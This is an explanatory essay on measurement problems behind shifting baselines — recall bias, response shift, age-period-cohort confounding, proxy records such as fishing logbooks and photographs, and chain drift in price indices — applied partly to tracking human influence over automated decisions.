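Recall bias is the error of remembering an earlier state incompletely or wrongly. *Is retrospective assessment of health-related quality of life valid?* points out that recollection is partly inference, so people's present state can affect what they remember.

*Having pity on our victims to save ourselves* summarises the psychologist Michael Ross's 1989 account of how this inference might work. A woman asked whether her opinion on immigration has changed, for example, would start from what she thinks now and work backwards, using her own theory about whether opinions tend to change. If she believed that they are stable, she would conclude that she had always thought much the same. Ross found that most people believe their own attitudes are stable, and so overestimate how consistent they have been. By contrast, *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions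 of Past and Future Personal Change* notes that people who expect change exaggerate the difference between past and present.

Ross and Michael Conway demonstrated the second mistake in a 1984 experiment. Students who took a study skills course later remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Students on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course hadn't improved anyone's grades, but those who took it expected to improve and adjusted their memories to fit.

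If Ross is right, personal amnesia and memory illusion could come from the same process. A loan officer who believes that computers always take skill out of a job may remember having more discretion than he did, while a colleague who thinks the job never really changes may remember having less than they did.

Retrospective answers can also conflict with what the same people reported at the time. Dupuis, Studer and colleagues (2023), in *Was retrospective change measurement conducted with Covid-19 containment inconsistent?*, studied 2,279 young Swiss men who had described their drinking, smoking, gaming and other habits before the lockdown of spring 2020 and again during it. In the second survey, the men also said whether each habit had increased, decreased or stayed the same since the lockdown began. About 90% contradicted their own reports on at least one habit. The test was fairly lenient.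 For gaming, for example, the researchers counted any amount between half and double the earlier one as stable. Even so, about a third were inconsistent about binge drinking, and between 40% and 55% about gaming, television series and online pornography.

Some of these contradictions may reflect real changes in the men's habits rather than failures of memory, because the first survey asked about the previous twelve months and some men completed it almost a year before the lockdown. Dupuis and colleagues show that researchers can't substitute one measure for the other, but they don't claim to know which is more accurate.

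### Seventy years of moral decline

The gap between retrospective and current reports can persist for decades. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 questions that pollsters asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether people's morals had changed. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said that morality had declined, and respondents were about as likely to say so in 1949 as in 2019. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

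Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked for survey questions that asked only about the present, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. They found 107 questions that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart, with 4.5 million respondents between 1965 and 2020. The answers hardly changed, whereas they should have become steadily worse if morality had been declining. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variance in responses.

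That figure is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds, because individual answers vary so much. Suppose the share of people who say that others are usually helpful falls steadily from 60% to 50% over the course of a survey. The year would explain only about 0.3% of the variance in the yes-or-no answers, although most people would consider that fall important. Mastroianni and Gilbert also ran a Bayesian test, which classed nearly all the changes as negligible. Their evidence is strong against the steep decline that people describe, but weaker against a slow one.

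Mastroianni and Gilbert also considered whether the words had changed meaning. People in Los Angeles might have called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, even though it was far heavier in 2022. They reply that most of their questions concerned specific behaviour, such as whether the respondent had let a stranger go ahead in a queue during the past year. The meanings of "stranger" and "queue" have probably not changed much. This seems a good defence of those questions, though a question about being treated with respect is more open to the objection.

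Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that bad behaviour attracts more attention than good behaviour but memories of it fade faster, so the present looks bad and the past looks good. If so, the illusion should weaken where people have few memories to distort. In a further study, 387 Americans rated how kind, honest, nice and good people were at various times. The ratings averaged 4.27 for 2021, 4.96 for the year the respondent turned 20, 5.13 for the year the respondent was born and 5.14 for the time 20 years before that. People apparently believed that the decline began around their own birth, whenever that was. Mastroianni and Gilbert accept that this result makes their explanation plausible but does not show that it is correct.

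They also found that older people perceived more moral decline over their lifetimes than younger people did, but only because their lifetimes covered more years. The perceived decline per year was the same. This complicates the research on shifting baselines, because surveys about morality would show the same gap in perceived change between old and young found in many of the studies Soga and Gaston collected, even if there had been no decline for younger people to overlook.

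### Fishers and their logbooks

Researchers can use catch records to measure how far memory drifts. Thurstan, Buckley and colleagues (2015), in *Setting the Record Straight*, interviewed about 250 fishers along the coast of Queensland, Australia, and asked them to recall good, typical and poor daily catches from different periods of their careers. The researchers asked for logbooks only at the end, so that nobody could look up the answers. They obtained usable records, some dating back to the 1960s, from 74 fishers.

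Fishers remembered good and poor catches fairly well. On average, a catch they recalled as good was larger than 89% of those in their logbook for the same period, and one they recalled as poor was larger than 18%. Neither figure changed significantly as time passed. However, fishers overstated their average catch for the past year by about 11%, although the uncertainty range included zero error. The overstatement grew by 0.65 percentage points for each additional year they looked back.

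At that rate, a fisher would overstate his average catch of thirty years ago by about 30%. If his real catches had never changed, his answers would still suggest a decline of about 15%. Overstating the past makes fishers exaggerate a decline instead of overlooking it, which is the opposite of shifting baseline syndrome. Thurstan and colleagues nevertheless present their results as support for the syndrome.

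Even fishers who remember their catches perfectly could mislead a researcher about how a fish population has changed. Daw (2010), in *Shifting baselines and memory illusions*, notes that better boats and equipment can keep catches high while the population declines, and that competition from other boats can make a decline look worse than it is. He suggests asking people when they last caught a particular species, since this relies less on remembering quantities.

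Other researchers have tried to reduce recall bias through how they conduct interviews. In *What can be learned from fishers' perceptions for fishery management planning?*, interviewers in Madagascar asked about catches around 2009, when a severe cyclone struck the island and gave people a date to remember. *Matching Fishers' Knowledge and Landing Data to Overcome Data Missing* asked about 2003, then 1993, then 2013, so that fishers would be less inclined to describe a steady decline. An interviewer at the bank could similarly ask a loan officer to describe the last time she overruled the software, and to date it by the branch where she was working. That would probably be more reliable than asking how much discretion she typically had in 2015.

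### When the scale itself moves

In the case of Los Angeles traffic, people apply the same word to different conditions, and better memory would not solve that problem. Medical researchers call this kind of change "response shift." A man with arthritis might rate his quality of life at 6 out of 10 both before and after his condition worsens, because he now regards any day without a wheelchair as a good one. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* calls such a change in standards "recalibration." Response shift also covers changes in what a patient values or in what he takes quality of life to include.

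It is hard to say how common response shift is. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* reviewed 150 studies and reported that 130 detected it. But the 150 studies tested for 4,868 effects, about 32 per study, and found response shift in only 16.3% of them. A study that runs so many tests will often find at least one shift, so the 16.3% figure is more informative.

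One remedy is a then-test, which asks people to rate their past again by their present standards. Suppose a patient rates her mobility at 60 both before and after an operation, which suggests that the operation achieved nothing. When her doctor gives her a then-test, she rates her earlier mobility at 40. This implies that she improved by 20 points and that her standards rose by the same amount.

The then-test is open to error because it relies on memory. A patient may have forgotten how well she used to walk, or may believe that operations work and infer that she must have been worse before, as Conway and Ross's students did after their course. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, states that its results probably mix response shift with recall error and that no valid method separates them. It therefore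 counts only differences of at least 10 points on a 100-point scale, which removes small errors but not a consistent bias. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* reports an attempt to adjust the then-test for recall bias among older hospital patients.

*Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* argues that researchers shouldn't dismiss then-test results just because people's theories of change influence them. Those theories may also influence ordinary answers about life satisfaction, and repeating the ordinary question doesn't remove that influence. This is a good reason not to treat the original ratings as the truth, but it doesn't show that the then-test is accurate.

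In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and his co-authors proposed another remedy, anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Chinese respondents claimed more say than Mexican ones, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for seven decades. Yet many Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of a man in one vignette who had no clean water, could not vote and suffered in silence. When King and his co-authors compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the vignettes, Mexicans ranked higher.

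Researchers can use vignettes in the same way to compare two dates. Suppose a survey in 2026 describes a customer who can complain about a refused loan but cannot get anyone to reconsider the decision. A respondent rates this customer's influence at 4 and her own at 6. Ten years later she still rates her own at 6 but rates the customer's at 7, so she now places herself below him instead of above him. The change in the customer's rating also measures how far her standard has shifted, which is what researchers on shifting baselines want to know.

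This works only if two assumptions hold. Respondents must use the same standard for the invented person as for themselves, which King and his co-authors call response consistency. All respondents must also understand the described situation in the same way, which is called vignette equivalence. Teresa Bago d'Uva and her co-authors tested both assumptions in 2011 with older people in England who rated their physical and mental functioning. The data contradicted both, although a less demanding test found no breach of response consistency for mental functioning.

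Vignette equivalence seems especially doubtful over long periods. A reader in 2026 may assume that the customer who can't get a refusal reconsidered will find another bank with human staff. A reader in 2046 with the same standards may assume that no such bank exists, and so rate the customer's influence lower. Spelling out the alternatives in the vignette would help, but nobody can anticipate every assumption future readers will make.

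### Age, period and cohort

Even if people always used a rating scale the same way, a difference between old and young could have several explanations. An age effect comes from growing older, a period effect from events that influence everyone at the same time, and a cohort effect from being born, or starting work, at a particular time. *Relationships Between Self-Rated Health at Three Time Points* shows how easily these effects can be confused. People remembered their health of five years earlier as better than people five years younger rated their own current health. This suggests that they overestimated their past health, but only if the younger group is similar to how they were five years earlier.

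Following the same people removes the need for a stand-in, but it doesn't fully separate the effects. A person's age $A$ always equals the survey year $P$ minus her year of birth $C$. Suppose the three effects are straight lines, so that what she considers normal is

$$y = \alpha A + \pi P + \gamma C,$$

plus a constant. Now add any number $k$ to the age slope $\alpha$ and the cohort slope $\gamma$, and subtract it from the period slope $\pi$. The prediction changes by $k(A - P + C)$, which is always zero. Infinitely many combinations of slopes therefore fit the data equally well, and a larger sample can't help.

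Suppose that in 2026 people aged 25 consider a level of 60 normal, people aged 45 say 70 and people aged 65 say 80. People's standards may rise by 5 points per decade as they get older. Or perhaps age makes no difference, and each cohort starts out with standards 5 points lower than the cohort born ten years earlier, as shifting baseline syndrome would predict.

Researchers wait until 2046, when the 25-year-olds are 45. If they still say 60, this counts against the age explanation, unless something else has lowered everyone's standards just enough to cancel the effect of ageing. Suppose instead that they now say 70 and that new samples give these answers:

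| Year | Age 25 | Age 45 | Age 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 2046 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

An age slope of 5 points per decade with no other effects fits the table perfectly. So does an age slope of zero, if standards fall by 5 points with each later decade of birth and a period effect raises everyone's standards by 5 points per decade. Perhaps a series of scandals made people of all ages more demanding.

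The table does show that 25-year-olds in 2046 had the same standards as 25-year-olds in 2026, but not why, which matters for predicting later answers. If only age matters, the 25-year-olds of 2066 will also say 60. If the scandals stop in 2046 and cohort standards keep falling, they will say 50.

Mastroianni and Gilbert divide change in a population into change within individuals and the replacement of older people by younger ones. A panel survey, in which researchers interview the same people repeatedly, can measure the change within individuals, but that change reflects both ageing and the events of the period.

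In 2006, Yang Yang and Kenneth Land proposed the hierarchical age-period-cohort model as a statistical solution. It fits an ordinary curve for age but treats each survey year and each cohort as a random deviation from an average of zero. These assumptions make it possible to calculate a single answer. Andrew Bell and Kelvyn Jones argue that this answer can be badly wrong. When researchers applied the model to rising obesity in the United States, it attributed the rise mainly to period effects. Bell and Jones simulated data in which cohorts had caused the entire rise, and the model again attributed it to periods.

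Defenders of the model replied that such simulations were unrealistic. Bell and Jones then applied the model to different selections from the same American health data. The results depended heavily on whether the selection spanned more cohorts or more years, even though the history of obesity was the same in each. This seems a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the model on steady trends. Bell and Jones prefer that researchers openly state an assumption, such as no long-run period trend, and defend it with outside evidence.

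Ethan Fosse and Christopher Winship suggested in 2019 that researchers could make weaker assumptions and accept a range of answers. In the example, the age and period slopes must add up to 5 points per decade, and the age slope must exceed the cohort slope by 5. If standards never fall with age and new cohorts never start with higher standards, the age slope lies between 0 and 5. If evidence from vignettes also suggests that events raised everyone's standards by at most 1 point per decade, the age slope must be at least 4, and cohort standards can have fallen by no more than 1 point per decade. Someone who doubts the vignette evidence can drop that limit, which widens the range for the age slope back to 0 to 5.

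Researchers can still detect sudden changes despite these difficulties. If people of all ages became 10 points more demanding in a single year, ageing and the arrival of new cohorts could not explain it, because both happen gradually. The difficulties apply to steady trends, which gradual disempowerment would be most likely to produce.

### A survey of influence over automated decisions

A survey of how much influence people think they have over automated decisions could deal with some of these problems by first asking about the present. It might ask: "Think of the last time a computer system made a decision about you. How much could you have done to change the outcome?" Respondents would answer from 0 to 10, much as they have long done for questions about political influence.

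The survey would also need questions about specific events, such as whether the respondent had asked a person to reconsider an automated decision in the past twelve months, whether anybody replied, and whether the decision changed. Like a question about letting a stranger go ahead in a queue, these questions should drift less in meaning than the word "influence". The wording should stay the same in every wave. If a question becomes obsolete, the researchers could give the old version to a random half of the sample and the new version to the other half to measure how much the wording matters.

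Every two years, the researchers would put these questions to a new random sample of adults. This would show whether 25-year-olds in 2036 report less influence than 25-year-olds did in 2026. They would also interview the same panel of people in each wave to find out whether individuals change their answers. People drop out of panels, and regular questions about automated decisions may make those who remain notice such decisions more. The researchers would check for both problems by comparing the panel with the new samples.

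Asking people to rate three or four vignettes alongside their own influence would reveal changes in standards. One vignette could describe a woman whose bank refuses her a loan, but who can call an employee with the authority to approve it. In another, the employee could explain the refusal but not reverse it. Both should include whether other banks offer anything better. If people's average rating of their own influence stayed at 6 while their ratings of the second woman's influence kept rising, and they still understood the vignette in the same way, then they would have lowered their standard for what counts as influence, and the stable average would not show it.

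The researchers could also test panel members' memories. In 2036 they could ask members what they had reported in 2026 and whether anyone had reconsidered a decision for them that year, then compare the answers with the originals. Errors about the event would show how unreliable memory was, without relying on the 0-to-10 scale. If members remembered events well but rated their earlier influence differently than they had in 2026, this would be better evidence of changed standards than a then-test alone. However, people may remember events more accurately than feelings.

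Slow change would take several waves to detect. If each wave is a simple random sample of 2,000 people and about half give a particular answer, the measured change in that share between two waves has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A decline of one point a year would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance for at least the first three years.

Perceived influence may also differ from actual influence. A customer who doesn't know that software refused her loan can't report that nobody was able to overrule it, so the researchers would still need the bank's records. They would have no survey wave from before 2026 to compare with, only people's memories and surviving documents.

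## How can a lost baseline be reconstructed?

Researchers who start measuring too late can sometimes estimate earlier values from a proxy record, meaning evidence surviving from the period, such as a logbook, a photograph or a bone. They calibrate the proxy by working out how it relates to the quantity they want, ideally using years for which they have both the proxy and direct measurements. They then use that relationship to estimate the past value, and state how wrong the estimate could be.

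Calibration assumes that the relationship between a proxy, such as tree-ring width, and the quantity it is used to estimate was the same in the past. For example, a tree might have grown rings 2 millimetres wide in years when a nearby weather station recorded 600 millimetres of rain. A ring of the same width from 1650 shows that 600 millimetres fell that year only if the tree responded to rain then as it does now.

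### Cod in schooner logbooks

In the 1850s, schooners from Beverly, Massachusetts, fished for cod with hand-held lines on the Scotian Shelf, a group of shallow banks south of Nova Scotia. The crews kept daily logs of their position and catch. *The history of ocean resources* (Rosenberg, Bolster and colleagues, 2005) uses a nearly complete run of these logs from 1852 to 1859 to estimate how much cod the Shelf once held.

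Their method depends on how quickly fishing became harder. Imagine a pond where an angler catches ten fish an hour. After people have removed 1,000 fish, he catches only five an hour. If his catch rate is proportional to the number of fish, half of them have gone, so the pond began with 2,000. More generally, if the rate falls from $I_0$ to $I_1$ after people remove $C$ fish, the original number was

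$$N_0 = \frac{C}{1 - I_1/I_0}.$$

On the Scotian Shelf, the catch per day and per ton of vessel fell by more than half between 1852 and 1859. Rosenberg and colleagues also needed the fleet's total catch, but most of its logs have not survived. Beverly crews had noted the other vessels they met, often with a rough figure for their catch. The team assumed that three quarters of these vessels fished the Shelf all season and caught as much as a Beverly schooner. The 571 vessels they could trace in shipping registers were about the same size as Beverly's, which gave the assumption some support.

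After allowing for natural deaths and young fish joining the stock, Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the Shelf held 1.26 million tonnes of cod in 1852. The modern estimate, for a larger area, was below 50,000 tonnes, about 4% of the 1852 figure.

The logs seem trustworthy. Fishermen's pay depended on the number of fish they landed, but merchants bought the catch by weight and the federal subsidy depended on the size of the vessel, so nobody gained much by falsifying the count.

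The estimate is more sensitive to the biological assumptions. Raising the natural death rate from 0.2 to 0.3 a year lowers it to 947,000 tonnes. Assuming that the stock reproduced at 125% of the death rate, rather than matching it, lowers the estimate by 26%, while assuming 75% raises it by 54%. These variants range from about 0.9 to 1.9 million tonnes, and even the lowest implies that the modern stock is only about 5% of the old one. None of them tests whether catch rates fell in proportion to the number of cod. If crews had emptied their favourite spots while cod stayed plentiful elsewhere, the true stock would have been larger than the estimate. However, a separate calculation from twentieth-century data suggested that the Shelf could support 1.15 million tonnes, which is close to the main estimate.

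The result matters for deciding when a stock has recovered. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in debates about New England's cod, many people wanted to treat 1980s levels as fully rebuilt. On the Scotian Shelf, the 1980s peak was less than a quarter of the 1852 estimate, and even the 1852 stock had already been fished commercially since at least 1539.

### Trophy fish in photographs

In Key West, Florida, passengers on fishing trips hung the day's largest fish on a board at the dock and posed beside them. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Historical Photographs Expose Decline in Florida's Reef Fish, New Scripps Study Finds* reports that doctoral student Loren McClenachan came across hundreds of pictures of these catches in a county library.

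In *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, McClenachan worked out the length of each fish from its size relative to the board in the photograph. The boards had not changed in size, so she could measure them directly. She then converted the lengths to weights with standard formulas for each species. She compared 865 fish from 1956 to 1985 with 410 that she photographed in 2007 on trips run by the same two companies.

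The average trophy fish weighed 19.9 kilograms in the late 1950s and 2.3 kilograms in 2007. The average fell mostly because passengers were catching different kinds of fish. Large groupers made up 66% of the weight in the earliest pictures, while small snappers made up about 70% of the fish in 2007. Bans in the 1990s on landing two of the largest groupers caused some of the change, but the average size still fell significantly when McClenachan left out protected species.

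The photographer may have taken or kept more pictures of impressive catches, whereas McClenachan photographed fish to measure them. This bias could exaggerate the decline, but it is unlikely to explain a nearly ninefold difference.

The inflation-adjusted price of a trip stayed between $40 and $48 for fifty years, and passenger numbers didn't fall between 1982 and 2006. McClenachan interprets this as a shifted baseline among anglers, though tourists may just have been paying for a day at sea. Either way, someone who judged the reef's health by the popularity of the trips would have missed the loss.

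### Better boats and bigger catches

Daw's warning that better boats can hide a decline also applies to official landings figures. *The effects of 118 years of industrial fishing* (Thurstan, Brockington and Roberts, 2010) compiles British landings of bottom-living fish in England and Wales from 1889 to 2007. Landings peaked in 1937, but by then steam trawlers had replaced most of the sailing boats.

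The team therefore divided each year's landings by the fleet's fishing power. They measured fishing power in smack units, with one unit equal to the catching power of a typical sailing trawler, or smack, of the 1880s. If 100 smacks land 1,000 tonnes, they land 10 tonnes per unit. If 100 steamers, each as powerful as four smacks, later land 2,000 tonnes, total landings have doubled but landings per unit have halved to 5 tonnes. Actual landings per unit fell by 94% over the 118 years.

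From 1924 to 1982 the government also recorded landings per hour of trawling, which followed almost the same trend. This is a useful check on the fleet's activity, but it isn't fully independent. Thurstan and colleagues adjusted the hourly figures for improvements in fishing power too, so an error in their estimates of those improvements could affect both series.

The index also covers the fleet's landings from every sea it fished. Between the wars, trawlers moved to new grounds in the Arctic and off West Africa, which raised landings per unit even though stocks at home had not recovered. Quotas complicate the last 25 years of the index. Landings per unit fell by only 5% after 1982, while the breeding stocks of seven major species around the United Kingdom fell by 43%. If the index had fallen as much as those stocks after 1982, its total decline would have been 96.7%. Counting discarded fish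 would reduce the decline, but even a generous allowance for them leaves it above 91%.

### Habitat recorded in ear bones

Some proxy records need no human observer. Fish have small ear bones that grow in layers throughout life and take up traces of metals from the surrounding water. River water carries barium, so a layer rich in barium suggests the fish lived in an estuary when the layer formed. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* (Lilkendey, Hegg and colleagues, 2025) uses barium levels to study where young snapper lived in northern New Zealand over 800 years. The study analysed 63 ear bones from old Māori rubbish heaps, 20 from commercial catches in 1975 and 130 from recent recreational catches.

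The team measured several elements from the core of each bone towards its edge. They compared the profiles with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two series to align similar patterns that occur at different speeds. They then sorted the fish into two groups. The group with high barium early in life contained 95% of the fifteenth-century fish, half of those from 1975 and 30% of the recent ones. Lilkendey and colleagues conclude that young snapper largely abandoned estuaries as sediment from farms and towns degraded them.

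The change in barium is suggestive, but the two groups overlap heavily, scoring 0.053 on a measure of separation that can reach 1. People could also have changed where they fished, and therefore which kinds of snapper they caught. Lilkendey and colleagues call New Zealand's industrial revolution in the nineteenth century a tipping point, but they had no samples from between the eighteenth century and 1975. Their data would look much the same if the change had been gradual, or had happened mostly after 1900.

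### Who left the evidence

Much of the evidence that survives does so by chance. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sea captains' logbooks reveal secrets of New England's fishing culture* describes a researcher's talk in a small Maine town, after which the president of the local historical society mentioned that it might have some logbooks. The society had logs from nine vessels. Chance losses make an estimate less precise, and it can also be biased if some kinds of evidence are more likely to be lost than others. Whitehead and Hare (2025), in *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, note that most medieval British accounts of wolves came from landowners, who had economic reasons to want wolves gone. The shepherds and hunters who lived closest to wolves usually could not write.

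The effort people put into recording can also change. England and Wales began collecting fishery statistics after a government enquiry in 1885 failed to reach firm conclusions without them. More records after such a change don't mean that more was happening. Observers may also have judged events by their own recent experience, as chroniclers in northern China apparently did with droughts. If so, counting the years they called severe would understate a slow trend towards drier weather. Records of quantities, such as the number of fish or the height of a river, are less affected by this.

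Witnesses can also have motives to distort their accounts. In the 1860s a royal commission asked fishermen about the Dogger Bank, a large sandbank in the North Sea. Line fishermen reported steep declines, while trawler crews said there were more fish than ever. The line fishermen wanted restrictions on trawling, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Plumeridge and Roberts point this out in *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline syndrome*, but they give more weight to the similar accounts from witnesses in different places. People with the same grievance might still exaggerate in the same way.

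Both groups could also have been telling the truth. Trawlers were exploring new parts of the bank and increasing their daily catches, while the older line fishery collapsed. The commissioners saw that total landings were rising and concluded that the supply of fish was not shrinking.

### Ten years of data on the Dogger Bank

In 2012 the Joint Nature Conservation Committee, which advises the British government, used data from the previous ten years to set conservation objectives for the British part of the Dogger Bank. One objective was to restore the "typical species" of the sandbank, but a species that had almost disappeared a century earlier would hardly look typical in recent surveys.

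Halibut shows how much such a period can leave out. According to Plumeridge and Roberts, a single vessel could catch more than a tonne of halibut in a day in 1840. Between 2006 and 2009, recorded landings from all vessels averaged 2.1 tonnes a year. Cod landings fell from 5,287 tonnes in 1913 to an average of 114 tonnes, a decline of 98%, although Plumeridge and Roberts give 84% in their summary of results. The cod comparison is rough in any case, because the modern figures cover the British part of the bank, which may not match the area used in 1913, and because quotas can reduce landings even when fish are available.

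The British objectives concerned the seabed and set no goal for restoring fish. In 2011, an intergovernmental group planning fisheries measures for the bank admitted that it lacked information about what condition to aim for, and expected new baseline surveys to help provide it. Plumeridge and Roberts reply, correctly, that further sampling of the present seabed cannot show what existed before trawling. Whatever target people choose, they should know that the bank once supported far more fish than recent surveys suggest.

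### Records of human decisions

Organisations that now use AI left records of how people made decisions before adopting it. They kept these records for other purposes, so each one shows only part of how much influence people had.

| Record | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Archived occupational task descriptions, such as old editions of the US Dictionary of Occupational Titles | Which judgements a job normally required | They describe a typical job, not who had the final say in a particular office |
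| Time-use diaries | How long people spent working or dealing with services | They often record paid work as a single block |
| Staffing tables | How many people had responsibility for decisions, and how many cases each handled | A job title can outlast the authority that went with it |
| Case files | Reasons, exceptions, corrections and appeals | Organisations destroy old files, and staff write down only some of their reasons |
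| Dated web archives | Whether customers could contact a person or appeal | They show what an organisation promised, not what it did |

Staffing tables allow a correction much like the one for fishing power. Say a bank once had ten loan officers who each worked 1,600 hours a year and together handled 8,000 applications. They could have spent at most two hours on each, on average. If two officers later sign off 40,000 decisions a year, they have less than five minutes for each. The number of decisions with a human signature has increased fivefold, but the time available for each has fallen by 96%. This calculation doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it gives only an upper limit on the attention each decision received, since officers also attend meetings.

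Case files could show more directly whether a person's judgement mattered. To calibrate them, researchers could observe current officers, establish which decisions they could really have changed, and ask readers to guess this from the files alone. If readers recognise 80% of the decisions that a person could have changed and wrongly include 10% of the others, the share they report, $p$, depends on the true share, $s$:

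$$p = 0.8s + 0.1(1-s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{p-0.1}{0.7}.$$

If the readers then mark 66% of a random sample of 400 files from 2015, the estimated true share is 80%, with a sampling error of about 7 percentage points either way. But if officers wrote shorter notes in 2015, readers might have recognised only 70% of the decisions that a person could have changed. The corrected estimate would then be 93%. A modest change in note-taking would therefore shift the estimate by 13 points, which is more than the sampling error, and reading more files would not reveal the change.

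The surviving files may also be unrepresentative. A bank might keep the papers for a loan until the customer repays it but delete refused applications much sooner. Researchers would then see the cases where officers used their discretion to help people, but few where they used it to turn people away.

Calibration will become harder as AI writes more of the notes, because a detailed file will no longer show that a person thought about the case. The bank could do some of the calibration now, while it still employs people who made these decisions without AI. Those employees could review a sample of old files and explain what the notes meant and which rules everyone ignored.

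The bank should also keep a random sample of complete files, including refusals, with personal details removed where possible. For each decision, it could record the software version, the software's recommendation, how long the officer had the file open and whether she had the authority to overrule the software. For a small sample, it could ask her to write down her own decision before she sees the recommendation. Otherwise, a researcher who later finds that she agreed with the software in 99% of cases won't be able to tell whether she was reaching the same conclusions herself or had stopped making up her own mind.

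## What happens when an official index changes its base year?

A bank could keep every file and still lose its baseline when it turns the files into an index. An index expresses each year's value relative to the value in a base year, which statisticians usually set to 100. From time to time they replace the base year and call this rebasing, but they use the word for two different operations.

In the simpler kind of base-year change, statisticians only choose a new year to equal 100. Suppose an index of loan officers' discretion stands at 100 in 2026, 80 in 2031 and 60 in 2036. If the bank sets 2036 to 100, it divides every value by 0.6, and the series becomes 166.7, 133.3 and 100. The fall over ten years is still 40%. The United Nations' *Measuring prices, volumes and productivity*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international rules for national accounts, calls this re-referencing and notes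 that it changes levels but not growth rates. Re-referencing can still mislead people if the bank's next report starts its chart in 2036, because the chart would leave out the earlier fall.

The other operation changes the weights, definitions or sources behind the index, and this can change growth rates too. *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, a draft chapter from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), explains that a consumer price index has three reference periods: the period set to equal 100, the period the weights come from, and the period whose prices are the starting point for measuring change. Someone who hears only that an index has "a new base year" can't tell which of these is new.

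### Why statisticians update the weights

A price index combines thousands of price changes into one number, so it needs weights that reflect how much people spend on each product. Let $p_i^0$ and $q_i^0$ be the price and quantity of product $i$ in the base period, and $p_i^t$ and $q_i^t$ the same for a later period. The three best-known price indices are

$$L=\frac{\sum_i p_i^t q_i^0}{\sum_i p_i^0 q_i^0},\qquad P=\frac{\sum_i p_i^t q_i^t}{\sum_i p_i^0 q_i^t},\qquad F=\sqrt{L\times P}.$$

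The Laspeyres index, $L$, is the cost of the old shopping basket at the new prices divided by its cost at the old prices. The Paasche index, $P$, is the same ratio for the new basket. The Fisher index, $F$, is the geometric mean of $L$ and $P$.

Suppose a shop sells 10 packets of coffee and 10 of tea, at 1 each. It then halves the price of coffee, and sales change to 30 packets of coffee and 5 of tea. The old basket cost 20 and now costs 15, so the Laspeyres index is 0.75. The new basket costs 20 and would have cost 35 at the old prices, so the Paasche index is 0.57. The Fisher index is 0.65.

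The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes differ because shoppers switch to whatever has become cheaper. The Laspeyres index ignores this switching, so it normally overstates the cost of living, while the Paasche index understates it. The United Nations chapter says that neither basket is better for comparing two periods, and that the Fisher index is the most suitable compromise because it uses both.

Any fixed basket eventually goes out of date. *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (Fox, Levell and O'Connell, 2025) studied household purchases of more than 290,000 everyday products, such as food and toiletries, from 2012 to 2019. By the last month, only 32% of spending went on products that people had also bought in the first month. Statisticians therefore update the basket so that the index reflects what people buy now, much as weather services update their climate normals.

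The IMF chapter recommends new weights at least every five years. To join the two series, statisticians collect prices for the old and new baskets side by side, preferably for a whole year. If the old index averages 120 during the overlap and the new one averages 100, they multiply the new index by 1.2 from then on. This is a splice. Chain-linking repeats it at every step, often once a year, and multiplies the results together:

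$$I_{0,t}=P_{0,1}\times P_{1,2}\times\cdots\times P_{t-1,t},$$

where $P_{t-1,t}$ is the price change between neighbouring periods, by whichever formula the office uses.

### How a chained index can drift

Chain-linking keeps the weights current, but it can produce a false trend. In the example, suppose the shop returns coffee to its old price in the third month and sales go back to normal.

| Month | Coffee: price and sales | Tea: price and sales | Laspeyres index, from the month before | Chained index |
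|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 10 packets | 1.00, 10 packets | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50, 30 packets | 1.00, 5 packets | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.00, 10 packets | 1.00, 10 packets | 1.75 | 1.31 |

Every price is back where it started, yet the chained index has risen by 31%. Coffee made up half of spending when its price halved but three quarters when its price doubled again, so the increase counts for more than the decrease. If the shop ran the same sale ten times, the index would rise to about 15 times its starting level, even though prices would again end where they began.

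Statisticians call this chain drift. A direct comparison between the first and third months avoids it. In this example a chained Fisher index avoids it too, because its weights come from both periods and sales recover immediately. But shoppers often stock up during a sale and then buy less than usual for a while. *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem* (Diewert, 2021) gives an example in which a half-price offer raises sales of one product from 10 to 5,000, after which they fall to 1 before returning to 10. Prices end where they started, but the chained Laspeyres index ends at 1.872 and the chained Fisher at 0.979. Diewert based the example on Dutch sales of a detergent, which rose about a thousandfold when a shop halved its price.

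An error of 2% per sale soon adds up. When Fox and colleagues chained a close relative of the Fisher index month by month, it showed prices of everyday goods falling by 16% over eight years, while an index designed to avoid drift showed them rising by 2.5%. In ten product categories, the chained index showed prices falling by more than half.

The 2004 edition of the international manual on consumer prices had recommended chaining indices of this kind every month. According to Diewert, it underestimated how severe the drift could be. Current guidance is more cautious:

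- The United Nations chapter recommends chaining once a year in most cases, because the forces behind long-run changes in prices, such as new technology, rarely reverse. It warns statisticians never to chain monthly or quarterly data that they haven't adjusted for the seasons.
- The IMF's manual on quarterly accounts prefers a Fisher index for changes from one year to the next in national output, though it accepts a chained Laspeyres index as a practical alternative.
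- For detailed sales data, Diewert recommends multilateral indices, which compare many periods at once.

One common multilateral method compares month $a$ with month $b$ by way of every month $k$ in a window of $T$ months, and takes the geometric mean:

$$G_{a,b}=\prod_{k=1}^{T}\left(P_{a,k}\times P_{k,b}\right)^{1/T}.$$

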